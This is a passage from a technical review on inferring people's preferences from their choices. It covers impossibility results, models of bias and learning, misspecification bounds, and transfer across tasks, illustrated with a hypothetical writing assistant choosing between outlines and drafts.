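Even a user who knows the downsides of relying on drafts may overrate them for some other reason, give in to the wish to be finished, or simply like drafts. Each approach so far assumes which choices are mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model they are the rarer choices, in models of learning they are mostly the early ones, and in models of drift behaviour can change without any mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to decide between such assumptions.

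### Three users with the same record

In one version of the example, the writing user knows that a draft is worth 0.2, guesses that an outline is worth −0.5, and learns after session ten that it is worth 0.9. A second user has always known their own tastes, but an outline really was worth −0.5 to them until session ten and 0.9 afterwards. Both users value a draft at 0.2 and have a β of 2, so in every session they choose the draft with the same probability, about 80% at first and 20% later. Any record of choices is therefore equally probable from either user, and observing more sessions would not distinguish them.

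A third user, for whom drafts are better by 0.7 throughout, also fits. They knew this for ten sessions, then came to believe the opposite, perhaps because colleagues kept praising outlines.

| User | True value of outline minus draft, sessions 1–10 | Same, sessions 11–20 | When the user is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | +0.7 | +0.7 | Sessions 1–10 |
| Drifted | −0.7 | +0.7 | Never |
| Was misled | −0.7 | −0.7 | Sessions 11–20 |

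All three will probably ask for an outline in session 21, but the third would be better off with a draft. So the ambiguity affects both how the assistant should judge the past and what it should do next.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. They assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour completely, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of data. Watching the person in other environments may not help either, because a planner can make different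 mistakes in each.

An assistant that makes no assumptions about the planner can't avoid large losses by being cautious. Suppose each option's reward lies between −1 and 1, so the most an assistant can lose in one session is 2. Whatever it does, it provides one of the two options at most half the time. If that option is worth 1 and the other −1, the assistant loses at least 1 per session on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for every policy, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

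### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- Everything the person did was worth 1 to them and everything else 0, and they always took the best action.
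- Everything the person did was worth −1 and everything else 0, and they always took the worst action.

Anyone who can describe the behaviour can write down each of these absurd explanations by adding a few lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the description of the behaviour, because it has to reproduce that behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to describe in detail how people go wrong. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to state by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, as a conjecture, that this detail makes the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones. They prove that reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation of the same behaviour, of nearly the same length. All of these claims assume a "reasonable"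 programming language, since a contrived one can make any explanation short.

The writing example shows the same pattern on a small scale. The explanations "learned" and "drifted" need the same five numbers: the value of a draft, an early and a late number for outlines, β, and the session in which things changed. "Habit" needs only three: how often the user takes drafts before and after the change, and when the change happened. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore means choosing "habit", in which the user values nothing, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer "learned" or "drifted" over the other.

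People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must therefore share assumptions that did not come from observation, and call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reward and what counts as roughly rational. A designer can give an assistant some of these assumptions, and ruling out the person who wants nothing is easy. But assuming that users are roughly sensible doesn't separate the learner from the drifter, because both are sensible.

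### Assuming what kind of mistakes people make

One way to tell them apart is to specify the likely mistakes and infer them together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and days as steps, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), but on day 30, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). Some of the simulated people foresee this reversal and plan around it, while others don't.

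In the main example, a person walks through a small town to lunch three times. Twice they end up at a doughnut shop, and once they reach a vegetarian café by a detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A Boltzmann observer infers that they prefer doughnuts and attributes the third trip to chance. In the model of Evans and colleagues, the detour is evidence that the person was avoiding temptation, and the probability that they prefer the café is 0.59. False beliefs can matter in the same way. If the noodle shop is closed and the person may not know it, walking towards it can mean that they like noodles best.

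Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which is indistinguishable from an even split with so few people. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single trip, and their three most common types of explanation were the three the model ranked highest. False beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of temptation. These results show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are right, because the walker was invented and had no preferences to check. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

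Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this and similar work assumes the way a person chooses stays fixed over time. The assumption holds for a lasting bias, but not for a user whose false belief about outlines disappears in the second week.

### Learning people's mistakes from tasks with known answers

Another reply is to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first train a neural network on tasks where the person's wants are known, to learn how that person turns wants into actions. They then hold the network fixed and search for the reward function that best explains the person's behaviour in new tasks. In a second version, where no rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

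Both versions inferred rewards from the behaviour of twelve simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. Six were basic types, including a short-sighted one and an overconfident one, and the other six were noisy variants of these. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an assistant could collect by acting on the inferred rewards. On average, the version with known rewards scored 89.5% and the version without them 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when it assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator and 67.0% when it assumed an optimal one. When the version without known rewards did not start from an optimal planner, its score dropped to 2.6%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

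Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because a network is a poor substitute for exact planning. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning model scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the version with known rewards. They conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are more favourable to the learned planner. The exact model did better for all six demonstrators without noise, even the biased ones, but it scored below 10% for two of the noisy ones and below 50% for two others, and averaged only 71.9%. At least in these grids, an observer whose model includes the right kind of noise can ignore several biases without much harm.

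*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns from data how behaviour relates to rewards, instead of assuming the relationship, and extends this to demonstrators who may be suboptimal in any way.

Tasks with known rewards have a weakness when the assistant's user is still learning. If the experimenter tells the user the reward for each option, this removes the ignorance that caused the early drafts. To capture that ignorance, the task would have to hide the rewards from the user but not from the observer. Shah and colleagues also need the person to plan in the same way in every task, which they call a strong assumption. It may not hold for a user who is experienced with emails but a beginner with long reports.

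In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use known rewards only to estimate β. In their simulations, five answers on each of four practice tasks were enough for the fitted β to work about as well as the true one. They also report that fitting β improved inference for real people, whose mistakes were not purely random. Setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low, because a high β makes the observer overconfident.

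This matters for the writing user, even though a lower β can't correct the sign of the early estimate. With β = 2, the first ten sessions favoured "prefers drafts by 0.7" over "prefers outlines by 0.7" by about 4,400 to 1. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 would put the odds at only about 8 to 1. That observer would still favour the wrong hypothesis, but at those odds would have good reason to try a few more outlines.

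### Asking the user

The assistant could also try to tell the three users apart by asking about the past. It could show the user their request from session three and ask which kind of help would have suited them better that week. A user who has learned should say the outline, and a user whose needs have changed should say the draft. The user who was misled would also say the outline, so the question doesn't detect false beliefs that the user still holds. Asking "Do you prefer drafts?" wouldn't separate any of the three, since each would report what they believed at the time.

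Armstrong and Mindermann list reasons not to treat such answers as final. The order of questions changes what people report about their own values. People see biases in others more readily than in themselves. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. An answer is also behaviour, so the observer needs a model of how it relates to what the person values. The answer may still be much better evidence than another draft, because the user knows things about session three that the choice didn't reveal.

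### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Every reply so far relies on a model of the user that will be wrong to some degree. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward function. But an incorrect reward function can still be close to the truth, and some errors are harmless. For example, a wrong β only rescales the rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

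*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how error in the inferred reward grows with error in the observer's model of the person. The model's error is measured by the KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the ones the observer assumes. The paper first shows that when actions are continuous, as in steering, a demonstrator can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record, so the average difference stays tiny. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely to exist.

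Their second result is more hopeful. Suppose that the logarithm of each choice probability, seen as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Better models of people then give a smaller bound on the error. The inequality bounds the squared error, so halving the bound on the error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

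The guarantee applies to a learner late in the process. If the writing user still takes drafts 30% of the time, when a fully informed user would take them 20% of the time, the divergence is 0.03, and the Boltzmann estimate is +0.42 instead of +0.70. The guarantee doesn't apply in the first ten sessions. The divergence is then about 0.85, but the larger problem is the condition on c. The user is acting on a guess, so the probability of each choice doesn't depend on what outlines are truly worth. This means there is no curvature, so c is zero and the formula gives no bound.

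Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for specific mistakes, including false beliefs about what one's actions lead to, which a user who is still learning how to ask would have. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for this mistake allows a divergence of 1,000 times the largest error in the person's beliefs about outcomes. An error of 0.01 could then produce a divergence of 10, so the bound offers little practical reassurance.

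Hong and colleagues simulated players of a spacecraft-landing game in which an observer has to infer the position of the landing pad. They imitated learners by stopping an algorithm's training early. The error in the inferred position grew less than proportionally with the error in the observer's model of the player. They then recorded ten people, who tended to crash early because they misjudged gravity, and trained one network to imitate all of them. As the observer's model moved from near-optimal play towards this network, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. This agrees with the simulations of Giles and Chan, where a roughly right model of learning was useful but ignoring learning was not. However, neither of Hong and colleagues' tests includes a person who changes during the record, because the simulated learners had stopped learning before the observer watched them and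 the human data merged ten people into one fixed player.

A mistake can even help an observer infer someone's preferences, if the observer models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gives the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they like more.

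### People whose values the experimenter knew

To test whether any of these methods recovers what people value, researchers need to know those values already. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2018), Nisan and Noti used values they had assigned. They analysed an experiment in which 120 participants, in groups of five, played advertisers bidding for five positions on a page. Each group went through 1,500 auctions in 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. In each group, a click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player.

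Half of the groups in the experiment used the auction rule that search engines commonly use, and half used a rule called VCG, under which bidding one's true value is always best. Within each half, some groups knew their values from the start, while others had to work them out from their earnings. The groups that had to work out their values are the closest match in any of these experiments to a user who is finding out what outlines are worth.

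The players learned, as their regret fell over the session in all four conditions. But they never settled, and changed their bids more often towards the end than at the beginning. How well they did also depended on the value they had been assigned. In the second half of the session, players with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value fell more than 50% short. Players with low values kept bidding too much. The values were assigned at random, so differences in character or education can't explain this. Nisan and Noti suggest that rational play frustrated these players because it meant ending up in the worst positions. An observer who trusts the bids could mistake a dislike of losing for a high value per click.

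So the assumption of low regret, which Nekipelov and colleagues used to infer advertisers' values, fits some people well and others badly. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018), the two researchers replace it with the weaker assumption that behaviour with lower regret is more likely. Instead of picking the value v that makes the player's regret smallest, they average over all possible values:

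estimate = Σ v × exp(−λ × regret(v)) / Σ exp(−λ × regret(v)).

Here regret(v) is the average regret the player would have had if their value were v, and λ sets how strongly people avoid regret. The average value of v takes account of the shape of the regret curve. In one game with a hidden payoff of 10, regret was lowest at 13, but it rose steeply above 13 and only slowly below it. With λ = 3, the average value of v was 10.2.

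The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each method. The first row comes from separate experiments, in which pairs of players chose repeatedly between two actions and the observer inferred one payoff at a time. The table includes two equilibrium methods for the common auction rule.

| Data | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action games, 108 sessions | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
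| Auctions, VCG rule | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Auctions, common rule | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Ignoring the bids and guessing the middle value of 33 coins for everyone would have given an error of 8.5. Under the common auction rule, both equilibrium methods did worse than this guess, and minimum regret did only slightly better. Quantal regret came within 6 coins of the true value for 82% of players under either rule. Its advantage held whether or not the players knew their values at the start, and for a wide range of λ.

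These are the strongest results so far for inferring values from people who are still learning, and they favour a vague assumption about human error over a precise one. The method doesn't model learning, though. It adds up regret over the whole record, so the order of the choices has no effect. For the writing user's first ten sessions, with λ = 3 and all differences between −1 and 1 equally likely beforehand, it estimates that drafts are better by 0.19. The sign is still wrong, but the estimate is much closer to the true value than the Boltzmann model's 0.69. Over all twenty sessions, both methods give zero.

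A more detailed theory of human behaviour might do better. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, tested four such theories on the two-action games. In one, players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. In two others, they respond to a small sample of their own payoffs or of their opponent's past moves. In the last, they react to how much more they could have earned. All four gave more accurate estimates than assuming the usual equilibrium. They came close to the true payoff more often than quantal regret did, but they made more large errors, so quantal regret had the smaller mean squared error. Avoiding large errors may matter more for an assistant that acts on its estimates. Noti suggests combining the behavioural theories with quantal regret. All four theories assume that players have reached a steady state, but a user in their first weeks has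 not reached one.

### How people explore, and how their tastes develop

A user trying out an assistant is in a situation closer to a bandit problem, which psychologists have long studied, than to an auction, which has prices and opponents. Robert Wilson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people with more choices ahead of them pick the less familiar option more often and also choose more randomly. Samuel Gershman found in 2018 that people's choices between two arms reflect a mixture of the upper-confidence rule and Thompson sampling. If users explore this way, the methods of Guo and colleagues and of Petriconi and colleagues each account for only one part of the mixture, since each inverts one of these rules. Both findings come from short laboratory games with points as rewards. The players already knew that they wanted points and were looking for the better arm, so the findings are weak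 evidence about how people discover their own tastes.

*From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013), by Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec, models product reviewers whose tastes change as they gain experience. Each reviewer can develop at their own pace, so the model can treat two reviewers as similar because they are at the same stage, even if they wrote years apart. On over 15 million reviews from five websites, it predicted ratings significantly better than standard recommenders and than models in which the whole community changes together.

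This suggests that personal experience matters in addition to fashion. It doesn't show whether the experienced reviewers have become better at recognising what they would always have liked or whether their tastes have changed. The model predicts equally well in both cases, so even 15 million reviews don't settle which is true.

### Data that could decide

The auction experiment suggests how to test this for assistants. Participants would use a writing assistant for several weeks and be paid for choosing outlines or drafts, under a rule they aren't told. For half of them, outlines would pay more throughout. For the rest, drafts would pay more at first, and outlines would pay more once participants had had time to learn the first rule. The experimenter would then know who had switched to outlines because they were learning and who had switched because the payments changed. Each method could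 be given the dated choices and tested on whether it can distinguish the two groups and recover the payments. None of the studies discussed so far has done this.

Experiments with assigned payments show how people learn to earn money, but tastes may work differently. To study tastes, an experimenter could control what users experience. Suppose a random half of a group of newcomers receives ten outlines before making any choices. If newcomers avoid outlines because they misjudge them, this half should then choose outlines about 80% of the time. If newcomers avoid outlines because outlines don't suit them yet, the extra experience should make no difference, and this half should choose them about 20% of the time. Eight outlines in a user's next ten choices would then be strong evidence that newcomers misjudge outlines. The same ten choices from a user who had not received the outlines could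 not distinguish learning from drift.

The experimenter would also need a measure of value that doesn't come from the choices under study. One candidate is what the same users choose months later, when they know both options equally well. If they have to wait longer for one option, their willingness to wait shows how strongly they prefer it. Treating this later choice as what they really preferred in session three is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The ten outlines may have shown the newcomers what they already liked, or given them a taste for outlines that they would not otherwise have acquired.

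## Does what is learned in one task hold in another?

Suppose an assistant has correctly learned that its user prefers outlines to drafts for a weekly newsletter. The user then asks for help with a two-line message, where an outline makes no sense, and later with their first grant application. The assistant hasn't seen the user make choices in either task, so it has to rely on what it learned from the newsletter.

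Knowing the user's favourite is not enough for this. Take three kinds of help and two possible users:

| | A: outline | B: draft | C: list of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second user | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If neither user makes mistakes, both always choose A, and their records are identical. When A is unavailable, the first user should get B and the second C, and an assistant that mistakes one user for the other loses 0.9. An observer that copies the user's last choice satisfies the best-response guarantee, but without A it would have to pick between B and C at random, losing 0.45 on average.

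A user who makes mistakes reveals more about their preferences. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 2, the first user chooses B 42% of the time and C 7%, and the second does the reverse, so each choice of B multiplies the odds that the user is the first rather than the second by about 6. Once the user settles on A, their choices no longer provide this evidence.

Even with the complete rewards for A, B and C in the newsletter, the assistant could not infer what to do about the grant application without assuming that something the user values is at stake in both tasks.

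### A known part and a shared part

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this assumption precise. In each task, the user's reward is

Y = R + θ*.

R is the reward for the task, which the observer knows and can differ from task to task. θ* is what the user cares about in every task, and the observer has to infer it. In their example of a self-driving car, R rewards the car for getting into a parking space, while θ* contains principles of good driving such as courtesy. A car that followed R alone might park successfully but block in the cars beside it. Zhang and colleagues make a similar split in *From Correctness to Preference*, where an agent learns from one reward for doing the task well and another for suiting the user.

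A single task can't identify θ*, because infinitely many values of it make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if R favours neither option and the user takes the outline, the outline could be better by 0.01 or by 1. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice, so that ambiguity is harmless. Amin and colleagues prove that any other difference between two candidates for θ* changes which behaviour is optimal in some task. The two users in the table differ by 0.9 on B and by −0.9 on C, so a task without A separates them.

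### When the observer chooses the tasks

An observer that can choose the tasks can set R so that the remaining candidates for θ* imply different best choices. Suppose the value of a draft is fixed at 0 and θ* for an outline is 0.7, but the observer knows only that θ* lies between −1 and 1. The observer can make the outline less attractive by a known amount, for example by making it slower, and see whether the user still chooses it.

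| Handicap | User takes | Remaining range for θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | outline | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | outline | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | draft | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | outline | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | outline | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Each task halves the range, so its middle is within 0.01 of the truth after seven tasks. Amin and colleagues run this search for all situations at once. In their construction, the person can stay in a situation or move to a reference situation worth 0, and one demonstration shows what they would do from every starting point. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of situations. A real user, by contrast, answers one such question at a time. Users also choose their own tasks, and an assistant can vary only some of the details.

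### When the tasks simply arrive

In the second setting, the tasks can come in any order, even the least helpful one. The assistant proposes an option in each task. If it falls short of the best option by more than ε, the user objects and demonstrates the best option. Otherwise the user gives no feedback.

Each option now has d features, such as how finished the text is and how much the user learns from it, and θ* assigns a weight to each. The assistant keeps a region of possible weights in the shape of an ellipsoid and acts on its centre, c. Suppose it proposes an option with features x, and the user objects and demonstrates x*. The objection implies that (R + θ*) · (x* − x) > ε. The assistant's proposal implies that (R + c) · (x* − x) ≤ 0, since otherwise it would have proposed x* itself. Subtracting the second from the first removes R:

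(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

This shows on which side of a cut through the centre θ* must lie. The assistant discards the other half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around what remains. Every objection shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion, and the region always keeps a small neighbourhood of θ*. The number of objections is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε),

which is of order d² log(d/ε). With ε = 0.1, this comes to 48 objections for two features and about 1,065 for ten. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee fewer than the order of d log(1/ε), so a better algorithm could save at most roughly a factor of d.

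The bound limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the assistant will find θ*. If the user brings the same task every day, the assistant can copy the first demonstration, make no further mistakes and learn nothing more. It also can't learn the weight of a feature that has the same value in every available option, even if it can set R freely. For example, if every kind of help with the newsletter teaches the user equally little, the assistant can't infer how much the user wants to learn from any number of newsletters.

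These results assume that a demonstration shows everything the person would do in a task. If it shows only one course of action, the bound grows to order d²/ε², again up to logarithmic factors. In that case, Amin and colleagues have the person take over where the assistant went wrong, because someone who started again from the beginning might never reach that point. With a writing assistant, the person would correct the bad paragraph instead of writing another text.

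### An expert in one task and a novice in the next

Amin and colleagues assume that the user acts optimally in every task and can judge every proposal. They say that a poor proposal should arguably not count as a mistake if the user doesn't realise it is poor. That is a reasonable way to measure how often the assistant surprises someone, but a learner may also object to a good proposal.

Suppose θ* is 0.7 in favour of outlines for both newsletters and grant applications. The user has mastered newsletters, but wrongly believes that for grant applications the draft is better by 0.7. The first task happens to be a grant application, where R favours the outline by 0.1. The assistant's range for θ* is −1 to 1, centred on 0, so it proposes an outline. Once R is included, the user thinks the draft is better by 0.6, so they object and demonstrate the draft. The assistant then discards every value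 above 0, including the true one.

Next come the newsletters, with R = 0. The assistant's estimate is −0.5, so it proposes a draft, and the user correctly shows it the outline. The range becomes −0.5 to 0, then −0.25 to 0, and so on. The estimate creeps towards 0 but never gets above it, so the assistant proposes a draft for every newsletter and loses 0.7 each time, no matter how often the user corrects it. One error in an unfamiliar task has led to unlimited mistakes in a task the user had mastered, and the bound no longer holds. (With several features, the new ellipsoid also takes in some points beyond the cut, so the true value may return, but nothing guarantees that it will.)

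The order of the evidence matters. If the assistant had first used the expert choices in the table above to narrow the range to between 0.6875 and 0.75, the novice's objections could have moved its estimate by at most about 0.03. It would then have kept offering outlines for grant applications, against the user's wishes but in line with their values.

Allowing for random mistakes makes a single error less damaging, provided the assumed β is not too high. Ghosal and colleagues prove that a suboptimal choice makes the true reward function look exponentially less likely as β rises. In the limiting case, where the user is assumed never to err, one such choice can rule out the true reward function.

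But a novice's errors are systematic, so they add up. Suppose the user chooses eight outlines and two drafts for ten newsletters, and eight drafts and two outlines for ten grant applications. A Boltzmann observer with one θ* for both tasks estimates no difference between outlines and drafts. The totals match those of the user's first twenty sessions, but discounting old choices no longer helps if newsletters and applications alternate, because recent choices are as mixed as old ones.

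### Weighting choices by competence

The natural repair is to give each task its own β, so that choices count for more in tasks where the user is more competent. Two explanations then fit the twenty choices above equally well. Either the user prefers outlines and chooses at random in grant applications, or they prefer drafts and choose at random in newsletters. To decide between them, the observer needs a little outside information about the user's competence. If it knows that the user is at least as reliable with newsletters as with applications, the first explanation fits about seven times better than any in which the user prefers drafts. If it also knows that β is 2 for newsletters, it estimates the difference at +0.69, which is almost exactly right.

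It does this by giving the grant applications a weight of zero, which discards the novice's choices without explaining them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) offers a model that could explain them. Demonstrator i acts on the weights θ* + ε_i, where ε_i is a personal bias, and has a precision β_i. The method estimates θ*, the biases and the precisions together, and more precise demonstrators have more influence on θ*.

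We can treat our user's two tasks as two demonstrators, each with β = 2. The newsletters then give θ* + ε = 0.69 and the applications give θ* + ε = −0.69. Any θ* fits if the biases compensate for it, and Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that in their model, too, the best-fitting θ* is not unique. If we assume the user has no bias about newsletters, θ* is 0.69 and the bias about applications is −1.39. The true values are 0.7 and −1.4, so under this assumption the method recovers both the preference and the novice's false belief. In their work, though, each person has one fixed level of skill and everyone shares one reward function.

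*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) lets skill vary with the situation, since one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. The model gives each person a list of skills and each situation a list of the skills it requires, and the match between the two determines how close the person comes to optimal behaviour. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%. But it learns how to act without inferring what anyone values, and it relies on many people who share a single best way of acting. With only one user, who takes the outline 80% of the time, it could not tell whether that user should take it every time and has an expertise of 0.6, or should take it 80% of the time and does so perfectly.

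Other methods also vary β, which controls how much each choice counts. In 2022, Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on both the question and the person answering it, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets β for each comparison based on its expected reliability, to reduce the effect of cognitive biases. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes β depend on the situation, but for several people who all pursue the same goal. Liu and colleagues note that the usual model still gives each annotator a single β across all contexts.

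No published method seems to estimate a user's competence in each task while also inferring the values that the user brings to all of them. Such a method would face a practical difficulty, because most reward models learn from choices between two options, which give little evidence of competence. *REALM* (2026) learns how reliable each annotator is without seeing any correct answers. For annotators with a true reliability of 0.9, it estimated between 0.81 and 0.99 on tasks with more than two options, but only 0.28 on a task with two. The simplest evidence to add to the choices would be how often the user has done the task.

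Weighting by competence can wrongly discount a real preference as inexperience, as it can in comparisons between users. For example, a user may have good reasons to want drafts for grant applications.

### Does one conversation help to predict another?

Few studies have tested the assumption of a shared θ* with real people. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing so in conversation. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. Language models then had to infer each person's other opinions, such as whether the person thought more accurate technology would increase support for cameras. The models also had to predict how the person's views would change under new conditions, for example if footage were kept for only two days. Predictions of change counted as correct if they were within one point on a five-point scale or two points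 on a ten-point scale.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The first four rows are for GPT-4o.

| Basis for the prediction | Opinions | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own interview on the same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| Demographic details only | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | – | 39.3 |
| The most common answer every time | 65.8 | 58.2 |
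| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |

An interview on another topic added almost nothing to demographic details when predicting a person's opinions. When predicting how those opinions would change, it provided about a fifth of the benefit of an interview on the same topic. In both cases, GPT-4o would have done better by ignoring the person and always giving the most common answer. When Qwen2.5-32B predicted changes in views on zoning from interviews about surveillance, its accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, well below guessing.

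Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic instead of representing the person. The results don't show whether the models missed a connection between people's views on cameras and their views on zoning, or whether there was little connection to find. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B are also old, and newer models might do better. The participants reported opinions about policy, which are quite different from choices between kinds of help.

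Shopping data are more encouraging. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave language models years of a person's real Amazon reviews and asked them to predict how that person would rate products in another category. GPT-5's average error on home and kitchen products was 0.43 stars without any history and 0.30 with the person's reviews of electronics. Claude Sonnet 4's error fell from 0.9 to 0.55. With reviews of home and kitchen products, the errors were 0.26 and 0.33, though possibly for a different group of users. Electronics reviews therefore seem to provide more than half of the improvement that home and kitchen reviews do.

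Book reviews helped much less, and on many measures were hardly better than no history. Zhang and colleagues explain that electronics and kitchen products share features that buyers care about, such as brand and durability. In Amin and colleagues' terms, choices in one task constrain the weights of the features the two tasks share. Adding less related histories could also hurt. For example, GPT-5's error was 0.35 with books, electronics and personal care together.

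Part of the improvement in predicting ratings may come from habits, since some people give five stars to almost everything. Ranking products by how much the person would want them is a harder test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5's top three scored 0.30 when it was given reviews from the three other categories and 0.61 with home and kitchen reviews. Everyone in the data had a long history, so these results don't show what happens when someone is new to a category.

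Two further studies provide weaker evidence. *PersonaLens* (2025) found that larger models adapted better to users but still struggled to stay consistent across domains, though its users were simulated. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) reports that a written summary of someone's behaviour with a recommender can guide a dialogue system for the same user. In another test, the researchers mixed film ratings from one dataset into histories from another. This can show whether a summary still works when interests are mixed, but probably not whether a person's taste in films predicts how they like a chatbot to answer.

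### Style and values

We should expect preferences about style, such as short sentences or an informal tone, to transfer between tasks more easily than preferences about consequences, such as how much a user wants to learn or how they weigh privacy against convenience. Almost every task offers a choice between longer and shorter texts, for example, so a user's choices in almost any task are evidence about the style they prefer. Even a novice can judge style on first reading. Many tasks involve no choice about learning or privacy, and when one does, a novice may not foresee the consequences.

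*PersRM-R1* (2025) fits this expectation. Its personal reward model still performed well on genres outside its training data. The researchers take this as a sign that it learned the principles behind a person's preferences. But they tested it on collections of texts by known authors, so it may have learned to recognise how a person writes. That would help an assistant draft a grant application in the user's voice, but not decide whether the user would be better off writing it themselves.

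A test that mixes style and values can make values appear to transfer when only style does. Suppose a model has learned from newsletters that the user likes short texts, and the response they prefer in grant applications is the shorter one 65% of the time. By choosing the shorter response, the model will be right 65% of the time without any information about what the user wants from the application. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual preferences, includes checks for such stylistic shortcuts. The best general-purpose model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. If models misjudge so many comparisons within a domain, some failures to transfer between domains will be due to model error and won't be evidence that people's values vary.

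### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to follow the same people through two kinds of task, one familiar and one new, and record both their choices and how often they had tried each kind of help. They would fit a model to the choices in the familiar task only and use it to predict choices in the new one. As in *HugAgent*, they should compare these predictions with predictions from a stranger's choices, the most common choice, the person's own choices in the new task, and the person's repeated answers. The options in each pair should match in length and tone, so that differences in style cannot explain the result. The researchers should withhold the person's favourite option in some rounds, because the rest of the reward function affects the choice only when the favourite is unavailable.

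They would also have to continue until the novices were experienced. Suppose a user's choices when writing newsletters predict that they will prefer outlines for grant applications, but they take drafts for their first ten. If they take outlines for most of the next fifty, the newsletter choices predicted their later preference better than their early grant choices did, and an assistant would have been right to give those early choices little weight. If they still take drafts after fifty more applications, having tried outlines often enough to judge them, their preference for drafts is probably specific to grant applications. In that case, weighting choices by competence would have led the assistant to offer the wrong kind of help from the start.

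## Whose judgement counts when the assistant changes the user

Following novices until they are experienced treats the experienced user as the authority on what they wanted. But the assistant determines much of what users experience, so the most experienced users are also those it has had the most chance to influence. If it mostly wrote drafts while helping someone with fifty grant applications, that may be why the user now wants drafts.

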